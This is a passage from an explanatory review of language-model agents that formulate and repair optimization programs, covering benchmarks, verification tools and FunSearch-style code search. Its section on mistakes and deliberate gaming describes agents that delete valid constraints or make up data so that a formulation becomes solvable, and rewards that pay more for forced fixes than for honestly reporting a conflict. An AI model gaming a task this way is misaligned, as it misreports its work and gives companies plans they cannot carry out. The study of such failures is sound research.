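Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by the first stage that went wrong. In 54.8 percent of them, that stage was modelling, mostly because the agent missed rules, encoded them wrongly, or wrote a formulation too large or fragile to yield a plan. In the remaining failures, the agent typically ran out of time or found a feasible plan that was not good enough. Configurations that ran longer or cost more did not reliably pass more tasks.

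In one of the easy tasks, a small modelling error produced a plan that broke the brief. A workshop with five 3D printers must plan 20 orders for the highest profit, and every order has a minimum quantity. GPT-5.4 added a yes-or-no variable for accepting each order and applied the minimum only to accepted orders, although the brief did not allow the workshop to refuse any. Its plan dropped three orders and reported a profit of 12,306, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's plan filled all 20 for a profit of 11,688. The solver used only the variables it was given in both runs, so the error was in GPT-5.4's formulation.

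GPT-5.4 also wrote a program to check its plan, and that program allowed refusals too. The same thing happened in a hospital task, where Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled two operations in different rooms at the same time, although both needed the hospital's only robotic scope. The agent had limited daily uses of the scope and allowed for turnaround within each room, but had not prevented two rooms from using the scope at once. SCIP reported a gap of zero, and the agent's own check found no errors. In a food-production task, GPT-5.4's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but exceeded a cap on Tuesday's chicken production. Its objective value was better than the proven bound, which is impossible for a feasible plan and should have been a warning.

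The hidden validators detected all three mistakes because people had checked the validators against the task's actual rules. A company that uses an agent to do its planning has no such validator unless someone writes one.

All fourteen configurations had access to four short written guides on formulating and repairing optimization programs. The guides may not have helped, since GPT-5.4 passed 42 tasks (39.25 percent) without them, four more than in the main results. Li and colleagues also tried nine guides written by experts. Compared with no guides, eight failures became passes and twelve passes became failures. The more specialized advice was most useful on hard tasks, but GPT-5.4 sometimes followed a standard method at the expense of the objective it was given.

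These differences may be partly chance, since each setting had only one complete run. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times without guides, and it passed 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. A lead of one task, such as GPT-5.4's over Claude Opus 4.6, therefore means very little. A company may care more about the 14 than the 47, because it would often run the agent once and use the result.

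### OR-License: work that clients had paid for

The most realistic test so far is *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which uses 31 tasks from consulting projects worth a total of $3.68 million. The projects lasted 4.7 months on average and employed about two experts each. The work includes blending coal, picking warehouse orders, moving shared bicycles between stations and designing trading strategies. Wang and colleagues removed identifying details but otherwise kept the clients' requirements and data, including their gaps and ambiguities.

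Most of the tasks are far larger than textbook problems. The smallest has about 110 variables and constraints, roughly eight times the average for IndustryOR, and the largest has about 16 million. OR-Space, another 2026 benchmark, also spreads each task over many files, but according to Wang and colleagues its tasks are rebuilt IndustryOR problems. It can test how an agent handles a folder of data, but not whether the agent can handle a real client's request.

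In OR-License, the first brief leaves out facts that a simulated client knows, and the agent can ask the client up to 200 questions while it works. A language model picks the relevant facts from a fixed catalogue, an ordinary program decides which of them the client may reveal (at most three new ones per question), and a second model call phrases the reply. The client knows the business but gives no advice on modelling. Wang and colleagues tested the client with 204 questions, five times each, and found that 32 of the 1,020 replies were incomplete, made unsupported claims or revealed too much. The client's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the agents' failures.

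Eleven models each attempted every task five times in Claude Code, with up to 12 hours per attempt and an hour per call to the solver. Hidden programs checked whether each delivery was feasible in all of the task's test cases and recomputed its objective value. For six bicycle tasks, experts also read the code to check whether it treated uncertainty as the client had specified.

### From feasibility and quality to one score

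Quality here compares the agent's plan with the experts' plan that the original client accepted. It is the experts' cost divided by the agent's when the goal is to minimize cost, and the agent's value divided by the experts' when the goal is to maximize value. For example, a plan that costs $105 where the experts' plan cost $100 has a quality of about 95 percent. A plan that is better than the experts' scores above 100 percent, and an infeasible plan scores zero.

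The main result, deployment-adjusted quality, is the average of these scores. If K of N deliveries are feasible and Q is the quality of each feasible one, the score is

(sum of Q) / N = (K/N) × (sum of Q)/K

The first factor is the share of feasible deliveries and the second is their average quality. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Feasible | Quality if feasible | Deployment-adjusted quality |
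| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.39 | 97.92 | 86.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.52 | 100.59 | 85.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.58 | 100.43 | 82.94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.71 | 99.06 | 77.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.42 | 100.03 | 77.44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.19 | 98.21 | 72.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.68 | 99.44 | 69.28 |
| Hy4 preview | 66.45 | 100.61 | 66.85 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 65.16 | 99.47 | 64.82 |
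| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.58 | 101.01 | 63.21 |
| Hy3 | 45.16 | 96.92 | 43.77 |

Grok 4.6, from xAI, delivered feasible plans in 137 of 155 attempts (88.39 percent). Those plans scored 97.92 percent on average, which gives an overall score of 86.55 percent, 13.45 points below the experts' 100. The 18 infeasible plans account for 11.61 points of that gap, or about 86 percent of it. The other 1.84 points come from slightly worse objective values on the feasible plans.

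When the models produced feasible plans, the quality was close to that of the experts' plans and sometimes better. Average quality varied only from 96.92 to 101.01 percent across models, while feasibility varied from 45 to 88 percent. The quality averages can't be used to rank the models, because each includes only the tasks where that model produced a feasible plan. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average quality but almost the lowest feasibility, and it may have succeeded mainly on tasks where good plans are easier to find.

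The experts' score of 100 percent is a convention that represents the final version, which the client had accepted. Nobody scored their earlier drafts. A client who sees that a plan is impossible will normally object, and the consultant will fix the plan. The agents could ask the simulated client questions, but it did not review their plans. The gap between an agent and an expert at the same stage of a project may therefore be smaller than 13 points.

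### The harness and repeated attempts

Three of the models also ran in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 85.02 percent in Claude Code to 93.59 percent in Codex, the highest in the study, and 92.90 percent of its Codex deliveries were feasible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained nine points, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost almost 29. Grok 4.6 therefore ranks first only among the Claude Code results, and a model's score in one harness may not predict its score in another.

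Models can also be unreliable in different ways that an average score doesn't show. The variation between runs that Wang and colleagues report implies that Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on only three tasks and failed five or six others every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on ten tasks, and there was at most one that it never solved. Repeated attempts would therefore help GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal but Claude Opus 5 only a little. An average run cost between $0.49 and $49.26, depending on the model, so a company could afford many attempts, but it would still need a way to tell which of the resulting plans were feasible.

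### Where the errors began

Experts read the agents' records and traced each confirmed error to the step where it began. They sorted the errors into eight categories: understanding the problem, reading the data, choosing decision variables, fixed constraints, rules that link one period to the next, uncertainty, the objective, and implementation. Implementation, which covers faulty code and output files, was the most common category for only two of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3 percent of its errors) and Hy3 (33.1 percent).

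For the other models, most of the prominent errors lay in the formulation:

| Model | Type of error | Share of the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | fixed constraints | 42.7% |
| Hy4 preview | rules linking periods | 28.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | rules linking periods | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | objective and uncertainty | 69.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | objective and uncertainty | 70.5% |

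Errors in choosing decision variables account for at most 31 percent of Grok 4.6's errors and 29.5 percent of Muse Spark 1.3's, since those shares cover all six remaining categories combined. These two models more often misjudged what the client wanted, or what the client could know in advance, than which decisions were available. This is mildly reassuring about their choice of variables, but the categories overlap. GPT-5.4's refusal of orders in the 3D-printing task, for example, both added a variable and weakened a constraint.

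This pattern of errors fits the scores. A mistake in the objective often leaves a plan feasible but worse, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 have the lowest quality in the table except for Hy3. A missing constraint tends to make the plan infeasible, which would explain why Claude Opus 5 matches the experts on quality but still fails more than a fifth of the time. However, the shares count errors, and one run can contain several, so they do not measure how many deliveries each type of error ruined.

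Many of these misunderstandings concern facts that an agent could have asked about. The models asked 86.7 to 98.3 percent of their questions before writing any solver code, and seldom asked the client anything once they had results. Late questions often led to a confirmed fix. For Hy4 preview, this happened with 71 percent of the questions asked after it had a complete plan but before the plan had passed the agent's own checks. For early questions, the share ranged from 10.6 to 37.0 percent across the models. Part of this difference comes from how a fix is defined, because an early question about an ordinary rule has no concrete problem to fix.

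The agents also did not consistently investigate surprises, such as a formulation that unexpectedly turned out to be infeasible. Wang and colleagues counted an investigation as complete if the agent proposed a testable explanation, ran an experiment, interpreted the result and changed something because of it. Grok 4.6 completed an investigation in 45 percent of the cases that called for one, and Muse Spark 1.3 did so in 24 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed no testable explanation in 41 percent of cases and still came second overall, so skipping an investigation does not always lead to a bad plan.

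A company may also want to run the program again next month on a larger problem, and the score does not measure whether it would still work. In 12.3 percent of tasks, the agents relied partly on listing possible combinations and comparing them, while the experts did so in 3.2 percent. This method soon becomes impractical as a problem grows. The experts divided a large problem into smaller linked ones in 41.9 percent of tasks, and the agents did so in 23.2 percent.

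### Why the two results do not form a trend

The best score in the main comparison was 35.51 percent on ORAgentBench in June and 86.55 percent on OR-License in October, but the two benchmarks use different scoring methods. For example, Qwen3.6 Plus's cycling plan reached about 95 percent of the reference value. It counts as a failure on ORAgentBench but would have scored about 95 percent on OR-License.

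Comparing feasibility alone removes that problem and narrows the gap, with GPT-5.4 at 57 percent and Grok 4.6 at 88 percent. But the agents in ORAgentBench had 45 minutes and nobody to ask, while those in OR-License had 12 hours and a client they could ask. The tasks also come from different sources, and no model took both tests. The change of harness that lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 29 points shows that the set-up alone can have a large effect. Newer models are probably better at this work, but measuring by how much would require running old and new models on the same tasks under the same limits.

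## Which modelling errors can a solver not detect?

Suppose the engineer leaves out the emission cap when formulating the two-product plant's problem. The solver then reports A = 20 and B = 60 as the optimal plan, with a profit of 1,800 and emissions of 120, which exceed the cap of 90.

The solver's proof of optimality is still correct, because it covers only the formulation. Multiplying each of the two remaining constraints, on machine time and labour, by 10 and adding them gives 30A + 20B ≤ 10 × 100 + 10 × 80 = 1,800, so no plan that meets both can earn more than 1,800. The solver cannot detect the omission because doing so requires comparing the formulation with the plant or the original request, and it has access to neither.

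Other mistakes have the same effect. In each of these cases, the solver reports the plan as optimal:

| Mistake in the formulation | Reported plan | Reported value | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No emission cap | A = 20, B = 60 | 1,800 | emits 120, over the cap of 90 |
| A's emissions entered as 2 instead of 3 | A = 10, B = 70 | 1,700 | emits 100, over the cap |
| No machine limit | A = 5, B = 75 | 1,650 | none this week |
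| Objective counts units instead of profit | for example A = 0, B = 80 | 80 units | earns 50 less than the best plan |
| Extra emission permits offered at 1 each, though nobody sells them | A = 20, B = 60, 30 permits | 1,770 | nobody can carry out the plan |

The missing machine limit is the hardest error to notice because this week's plan and profit are both right. If the regulator later raised the cap to 130, the same program would recommend making 25 of A and 55 of B, which takes 105 machine hours. The invented permits matter most for the safety claim. Whoever wrote the formulation added an option the plant does not have, and the solver used it because each permit costs 1 and brings in 5.

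Language models correct mistakes that a solver cannot detect much less often than they correct crashes. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt the IndustryOR problems and then reconsider its failures up to three times. It corrected 66.7 percent of the programs that had crashed or turned out infeasible, but only 21.4 percent of those that had run and returned a wrong answer. The test set was small, so the exact rates are imprecise, but the difference is expected because a program that runs and returns a wrong answer produces no error message.

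### ReLoop changes a number and solves again

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, create the missing signal by changing the data. If a constraint is really in the program, a drastic change to its limit should change the answer. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model reads the request and lists up to ten constraints and ten parts of the objective that ought to be there, with the number that governs each.
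2. ReLoop changes one of these numbers. It multiplies a capacity or a cost by 0.001, a demand or a revenue by 100, and anything else by 0.01.
3. The solver runs again, and ReLoop computes r = |z′ − z*| / |z*|, where z* is the old objective value and z′ the new one.
4. If r is below 5 percent, ReLoop concludes that something is probably missing and asks the model for a repair. Between 5 and 30 percent it only records the result, and above 30 percent it treats the part as present. A constraint also passes if the change makes the problem infeasible.

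In the plant example, the test would cut the emission cap from 90 to 0.09. Profit would fall from 1,650 to 1.80 in the correct formulation. If the formulation omits the cap, profit stays at 1,800, so r is zero and ReLoop issues a warning. The change has to be large because many constraints are slack. Cutting machine time from 100 hours to 90, for example, would not affect profit even in the correct formulation, since the best plan uses only 85.

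Finding an omission does not guarantee that it will be repaired. Lian and colleagues noticed that models sometimes made up data while repairing a program, so ReLoop rejects repairs that overwrite the data. It also returns to the old program if a repair changes the objective value by more than 4 percent. Restoring the emission cap lowers the plant's profit by 8.3 percent, from 1,800 to 1,650. Under the published rule, ReLoop would therefore detect the missing cap, add it, and then discard the correct program, although the user would still get the warning. Restoring the machine limit would not trigger the rule, because the profit stays at 1,650. The rule tends to block the repairs that change the plan most.

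### More programs ran, and more of them were wrong

Lian and colleagues tested ReLoop on 190 retail stock-planning problems that they built from 38 templates. Products expire, substitute for one another and compete for storage, so many constraints interact. For most of the problems, an answer is correct if its objective value is within 0.01 percent of the reference. Their strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced these results in percent. The last column is the difference between the other two:

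| Method | Ran and returned a plan | Correct | Ran but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 72.1 | 22.6 | 49.5 |
| With a four-stage prompt | 93.7 | 31.1 | 62.6 |
| With repair of crashes and infeasible programs | 99.5 | 31.1 | 68.4 |
| With the test that changes numbers | 100.0 | 31.1 | 68.9 |

With ReLoop, the share of correct answers rose from 22.6 to 31.1 percent, and the share of programs that ran rose from 72.1 to 100 percent. The study's summary credits ReLoop as a whole, but the entire gain in correctness came from the prompt, which tells the model to analyse the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and compare it with the request. Changing the numbers added nothing on these problems. Silent errors rose from about half of the answers to more than two thirds, because many programs that used to crash now ran and returned a wrong plan. A company may be worse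 off with a wrong plan than with a crash it would have noticed.

Some of the wrong answers may come from a flaw in the benchmark. The sample prompt printed by Lian and colleagues says that each product's output goes to the warehouses in fixed shares, but their printed reference formulation lets each warehouse order its own amount. These rules can give different costs when storage is tight, and no model solved any problem in the group that tests tight storage and supply. The sample prompt comes from a different group, so the mismatch may not explain those failures.

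The test worked better on MAMO ComplexLP, where a mistake is more often a single missing piece. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 percent, correcting eleven answers and making two correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues say that on the retail problems the models had usually got the structure of the whole problem wrong, and that the solution to such a formulation can still change plausibly when a number changes.

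Wrong coefficients also go undetected. If the engineer enters A's emissions as 2, cutting the cap still makes the profit collapse, so the faulty constraint passes. ReLoop uses the same language model to write the program and to list what should be in it, so the model may overlook the cap both times.

The test must also change the right number. As *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out, changing a capacity requires knowing which number in the program is the capacity, and ReLoop leaves that to a language model. If the model mistook the plant's labour limit for the emission cap, the profit would still collapse, and ReLoop would record the missing cap as present. The proposed remedy is to have the model write a table of all the data and each number's role before modelling. A program can then check the table separately.

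*ORSMT* (2026) tests ReLoop much more harshly, on 1,905 outputs that a logic-based check had already refuted. In 1,114 of them, the program allowed plans that it should have excluded. ReLoop reached a decision on 1,109 of these and passed 1,090. *ORSMT* describes the results as execution passes, which may refer only to ReLoop's first layer, which checks whether a program runs and has a solution. If so, the figures show that passing this layer is weak evidence of correctness, but they don't measure how well the test that changes numbers works.

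### VeriSimpl has a language model judge concrete plans

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to generate plans and a language model to check them. The language model first writes up to ten candidate programs. For each constraint in a candidate, the solver looks for three plans: one that meets the constraint with room to spare, one exactly at the limit and one that breaks it. The language model classifies each plan as allowed or not, based on the original request. Each disagreement between the language model and the candidate program lowers that program's score.

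This can catch the wrong coefficient that ReLoop misses. With A's emissions entered as 2, the solver could return the plan A = 10, B = 70, which would appear to be exactly at the emission limit of 90. The language model would calculate 3 × 10 + 70 = 100 and reject the plan. Abdul Rahman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program divided a timber company's storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000 and so treated a stock of 21 as too much. A language model can easily see that it is not.

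To check the objective, VeriSimpl gives the language model the best plan with one value left out, such as the total profit, and asks it to work out that value. This is much easier than solving the whole problem. VeriSimpl then returns the highest-scoring candidate as the answer.

With GPT-4o, VeriSimpl averaged 65.5 percent accuracy over four benchmarks, while a simpler method that only repairs programs after error messages averaged 59.1 percent. With DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, VeriSimpl averaged 72.8 percent and the simpler method 67.9 percent.

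The more useful result for a company is the clean pass, when the language model's answers match the solver's on every question. On average, 91.5 percent of the programs with a clean pass were correct with GPT-4o, but only 34.2 percent of the correct programs got a clean pass. With R1, the figures were 78.5 and 23.0 percent. On the 269 NL4Opt problems, the published rates for GPT-4o imply about 82 clean passes, of which six were wrong. A planner could review those 82 less closely but would still have to check the other 187 in full.

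VeriSimpl generates questions only about constraints that are in the program, so it cannot ask about a missing emission cap. A question about another constraint may reveal the omission by chance. The solver's plan at the labour limit would be A = 20 and B = 60, and a language model that compares this plan with the whole request should detect the emissions problem. Abdul Rahman and colleagues still list entirely omitted requirements as a weakness. They also found wrong programs that passed because the model had misread the request the same way twice, for instance by misunderstanding "start time" in a shift schedule.

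The method also takes the decision variables as given, so it isn't designed to catch a variable for buying permits that nobody sells. The number of questions is another obstacle. A formulation with 1,000 constraints would need up to 3,000 questions for each candidate, plus any about the objective.

### SemOPT trains a judge

Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read a request and a program and score how well they match. The training data pair a correct program with a wrong one for the same request, and training minimizes

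−log σ(R(P, C⁺) − R(P, C⁻))

where R is the score, P the request, C⁺ the correct program and C⁻ the wrong one. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct program scores much higher.

When SemOPT receives a new request, a language model writes a program and the judge scores it. If the score is high enough, SemOPT accepts the program. Otherwise it searches for a better one in three layers: the modelling strategy, the mathematics and the code. The strategy layer includes the choice of decision variables, so the search can change the variables as well as the equations. The earlier tree search by Astorga and colleagues also reconsidered variables, but it used a general model to evaluate each branch, whereas SemOPT uses a judge trained for that purpose.

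The judge has a weakness that comes from its training data. Zhou and colleagues first sorted the programs by objective value. Under that rule, a plant program without the machine limit counts as correct because it returns 1,650. To partly correct for this, they inserted errors into correct programs and labelled the results as wrong, even where the objective value might not have changed. How well the judge handles such cases therefore depends on which errors they thought to insert.

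SemOPT's headline gain is 7.6 percentage points over the strongest competing method on three difficult benchmarks. For that figure, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct, and a user would still have to find out which one. When the judge picks the answer, the average gain is about 3.7 points. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 42, 111 and 18 problems. If those are the sizes, SemOPT solved about two, three and one more problems than its best competitor, and differences that small could be due to chance.

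### OptArgus audits the formulation and the code

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that compares the request, the written formulation and the code. A conductor sends each case to specialist language models for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the implementation, which work from a list of 83 types of error. One specialist might detect that "exactly two" has become "at most two", and another that a constraint in the formulation is missing from the code.

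Unlike ReLoop and VeriSimpl, OptArgus has a component that checks whether the formulation includes the right decisions. The variable specialist could flag the invented permits, and the constraint specialist looks for rules in the request that are missing from the formulation, such as the forgotten cap. But these checks depend on how the specialists interpret the request. If the request is ambiguous, or if the specialists misread it as the original model did, no calculation will show that they are wrong.

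Li, Guo and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single model that does the whole audit in one pass. They used 484 correct formulations, 1,266 with inserted errors and 6,292 ordinary outputs from language models, which specialists had labelled. OptArgus raised fewer false alarms, located the inserted errors more accurately and was better at detecting errors in the ordinary outputs. OptArgus does not write a better formulation, so these results cannot be compared with the accuracy gains of SemOPT or VeriSimpl.

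The labels also show that, for some models, up to 31.1 percent of the answers with the right optimal value contained a structural error. Accuracy scores and training rewards based on the objective value count all of those answers as correct.

### When the solver reports that no plan exists

When a formulation is infeasible, an agent has to edit the rules to get a plan. Suppose a factory has promised x units to one customer and y to another:

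- x ≥ 60
- y ≥ 50
- x + y ≤ 100 (capacity)

The two orders total at least 110, which is more than the factory can make. These constraints form an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a group of conflicting constraints in which removing any one ends the conflict. SCIP's diagnostic tool finds such groups. If the formulation also required x ≤ 90, that constraint would not belong to the IIS, because the conflict exists without it.

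Solvers can reliably compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a minimal set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied, but the IIS does not show which constraint is wrong. Someone may have typed 50 instead of 30, or the model may have the wrong capacity. It's also possible that every number is right and the factory has promised more than it can deliver. In that case, editing the model would be a mistake, and the agent should report the conflict to a manager.

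Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) built *ORLoopBench* to measure how well models repair such conflicts. They inserted errors into working formulations and kept the cases with a single known fix. An agent sees the request, the broken program and the IIS. It can inspect, relax, rewrite or drop constraints, and the solver runs again after each change. The published set has 5,362 problems, and the main comparison tested 26 models on 450 linear ones.

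The usual score is the percentage of problems solved to optimality after at most five repair steps. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task, scored 95.3 percent, and the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 92.4 percent. On problems with integer variables, another version of the Qwen model scored 87.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.0 percent.

Those scores do not measure correct repairs, since an agent can make a formulation solvable by dropping constraints until the conflict disappears. Ao and colleagues therefore use three further checks:

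- Diagnostic accuracy is the share of the truly conflicting constraints that the agent named. The trained model averaged 62.4 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 47.8 percent, although it repaired 86.2 percent of the problems.
- Objective preservation compares the repaired formulation's optimal value with that of the original.
- In training, a faithfulness penalty applies when the agent edits a constraint outside the IIS. Without it, models often reached a solution through indirect fixes that hid the original error.

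Objective preservation would catch the deletion of the plant's emission cap, because the profit would rise to 1,800, but it would not catch the deletion of the machine limit. The faithfulness penalty does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong constraint within the IIS, such as the second customer's order in the factory example.

In a separate test, models rewrote entire integer programs instead of editing individual constraints. The solver found an optimal solution for 90 percent of GPT-5.4's programs, but only 28.2 percent kept the correct objective. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 85 and 22.4 percent. Letting the agent edit only individual constraints avoids this failure because it leaves the objective unchanged.

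### OptiRepair checks whether the repaired plan makes sense

Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *OptiRepair*, add a second phase to the repair. Their 976 problems describe supply chains with two to five stages, from a factory to a retailer, over 12 to 24 periods. The inserted errors include inflated demand, wrong delivery times and capacities that are too low. An agent has 20 steps to make the formulation solvable. A program then examines the plan with up to five checks from inventory theory:

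- Stock at each stage should stay near a sensible target level.
- Orders should not fluctuate far more at the factory than at the shop.
- Stages near the customer should not hoard stock.
- Storage costs and the objective should match the request.
- Order quantities should not swing wildly from one period to the next.

Suppose an agent removes a capacity limit to resolve a conflict, and the new plan has one stage ordering ten times what it can handle. The solver accepts that plan, but these checks may reject it. If they do, the agent learns which property the plan lacks and gets up to three attempts to fix it.

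On the 284 test problems, 22 general models made an average of 27.6 percent of the formulations solvable, and 21.3 percent also passed the checks. The best of these models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reached 42.2 percent. A pair of specially trained models with 8 billion parameters each made 97.2 percent of the formulations solvable, and 81.7 percent also passed the checks, so about one in six of the formulations they made solvable still failed.

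The general models did much worse here than on ORLoopBench, mainly because in long supply chains the IIS often points away from the original mistake. If someone inflates the shop's demand, for example, the conflict may appear at the factory's capacity limit. The best general models solved 0 to 7 percent of the problems with inflated demand or a wrong time index. They solved 63 to 77 percent when the error was an impossible stock balance, which the IIS points to directly.

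Ao and colleagues conclude that about one in four of the general models' feasible repairs were unsound. The estimate is probably too high, because three of the 22 models mostly failed the second phase by answering in the wrong format. Among the other 19, an average of 13.3 percent of feasible repairs failed. These failures remained after the agent had received feedback, so the first repairs may have been unsound more often.

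Passing the five checks is limited evidence that a repaired program is correct. As described, none of them directly compares the program's capacities with those in the request, so a modest increase in capacity could produce a smooth, plausible plan that the factory can't carry out. The benchmark also skips some checks depending on which error it inserted, which a company wouldn't know.

### Mistakes and deliberate gaming

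An agent may leave out a constraint because it misread the request, or because leaving it out is the easiest way to get a result that counts as success. Both produce the same formulation. A clearer request may prevent a misreading, but it won't stop an agent that understands the constraint and gains from ignoring it.

The tests in OptArgus, SemOPT and VeriSimpl can show that a formulation differs from the request, but not why. The expert classification of errors in OR-License does not show why either. Most of these errors look like ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to game the task. For example, the retail models often reversed the direction in which one product can replace another, which would give an agent no obvious advantage.

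The reason the model made up data in ReLoop is less clear. The model had received a list of problems to fix, and changing the data could make a problem disappear without fixing the formulation. But Lian and colleagues don't report how often the model did this or what it wrote beforehand, so it may just have rewritten the data carelessly.

ORLoopBench offers the best evidence that rewards can encourage shortcuts, because the indirect fixes were common when training did not penalize them. The published reward is

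R = 0.5 × outcome + 0.3 × diagnosis + 0.2 × efficiency

where the outcome is 100 for a solvable formulation and −50 otherwise, the diagnosis is the percentage of conflicting constraints that the agent names, and the efficiency is −1 per step. An edit outside the IIS costs 20 points. An agent that names none of the conflicting constraints but forces a solution with such an edit still earns about 30 points. An agent that names all of them and stops without a repair earns about 5. Every problem in the set has a fix, so the training never rewards an agent for correctly reporting that the rules cannot all be met.

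OptiRepair's reward has a similar gap. A solvable formulation that fails the checks earns 75 points, while an infeasible one loses 50. Ao and colleagues trained separate models for the two phases partly because a single model trained for both can restore feasibility by deleting cost constraints. They don't report how often this happens, and neither study shows that a model had identified a rule as valid before removing it.

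ORLoopBench stores both the constraints an agent blames and the edits it makes, which is much of the data needed to test whether rewarding feasibility leads agents to delete valid requirements. If an agent correctly blamed a mistyped capacity but then deleted a customer's order, it probably didn't delete the order because it misread the problem. Running the same problems with and without a reward for feasibility would show whether the reward caused the deletion. Ao and colleagues report only separate averages for diagnoses and repairs, so their results don't show how often an agent's repair failed to match its diagnosis in the same run.

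## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for algorithms, and what happens when the scoring is flawed?

The agents described so far write a formulation, and a solver turns it into a single plan. A language model can also write the planning rule. In evolutionary code search, the model rewrites a program many times, a separate program called the evaluator scores each version, and the model then rewrites the best versions again. The search can work even if most of the model's suggestions are useless, because it keeps only the ones that score well. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator calculates the score.

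In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a large language model to search for programs. It found a larger "cap set" (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. They also applied it to bin packing, a simple model of many loading and scheduling tasks.

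### Packing bins one item at a time

A bin-packing program has to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, it must place each item as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. Two simple, common rules are first fit, which puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it into the bin where it leaves the least space.

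FunSearch keeps most of the packing program fixed. This fixed part, the skeleton, takes each item, calls a short function that gives every bin a score, and puts the item into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch may rewrite only the short function. If g is the space that would remain in a bin after adding the item, best fit is the function

score = −g

A different function could reserve nearly full bins for items that fill them almost exactly:

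score = 100 if g ≤ 1, otherwise g

Suppose each bin holds 10 units and two open bins have 5 and 7 units free. Items of size 3, 5 and 4 arrive in that order, and the program opens a new bin only when no open bin has room. The free space then changes as follows:

| Rule | Start | After the 3 | After the 5 | After the 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fit | 5 and 7 | 2 and 7 | 2 and 2 | 2, 2, and 6 in a third bin |
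| New rule | 5 and 7 | 5 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

The new rule saves a bin here. But if an item of size 7 had arrived after the 3, best fit would have left room for it, and the new rule would have needed a third bin. Neither rule is better for every sequence, so the evaluator has to use sequences like those expected in practice.

### The FunSearch loop

People first supply the evaluator, the skeleton and a starting version of the open function, which for bin packing was best fit. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

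1. It picks two earlier versions of the function and puts them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the empty header of a third version.
2. The language model writes the body of the third version.
3. The evaluator runs the new function on a set of packing problems. It discards functions that crash, exceed the time or memory limit, or produce an invalid packing.
4. FunSearch stores the remaining functions with their scores.

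Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a fast model for writing code, without extra training on these problems, and drew about a million samples from it for their results. They chose speed over quality because the evaluator would reject bad suggestions.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions, called islands, because a loop that always built on the current best function could get stuck on one mediocre idea. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the new function to that island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the top function from a surviving island.

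Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that have the same score on every test. It chooses group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's overall score and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If an island has two groups whose scores differ by 1, the better group has a 73 percent chance at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5. T falls as the island fills up and periodically returns to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying varied ideas and refining the best ones. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter functions, which also makes the results easier to read.

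### Gains over the standard rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the evolved rules on standard datasets, of which OR1 has the fewest items and OR4 the most. They also used simulated items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a pattern found in many real scheduling workloads. The figures show how many more bins each rule used, in percent, than a lower bound on what any packing would need:

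| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

For a load that needs at least 10,000 bins, an excess of 3.79 percent means 379 extra bins, and an excess of 0.03 percent means three. Several of the evolved rules, like the example above, use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger space that a later item might fill.

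FunSearch evolved the rule for the standard datasets only on problems the size of OR1, yet the rule's advantage grew on larger ones. This is good evidence that the search found a general strategy rather than just fitting the rule to its practice problems. Every bin-packing run also beat the standard rules, whereas only 4 of 140 cap-set runs found the record cap set. But the items were simulated, and the two standard rules are very simple. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier evolved rules that matched both, and rules that kept track of past items and beat best fit.

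### What AlphaEvolve opened up

FunSearch could change one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that can change much more. They compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code it can change | one function, 10 to 20 lines | an entire file, hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
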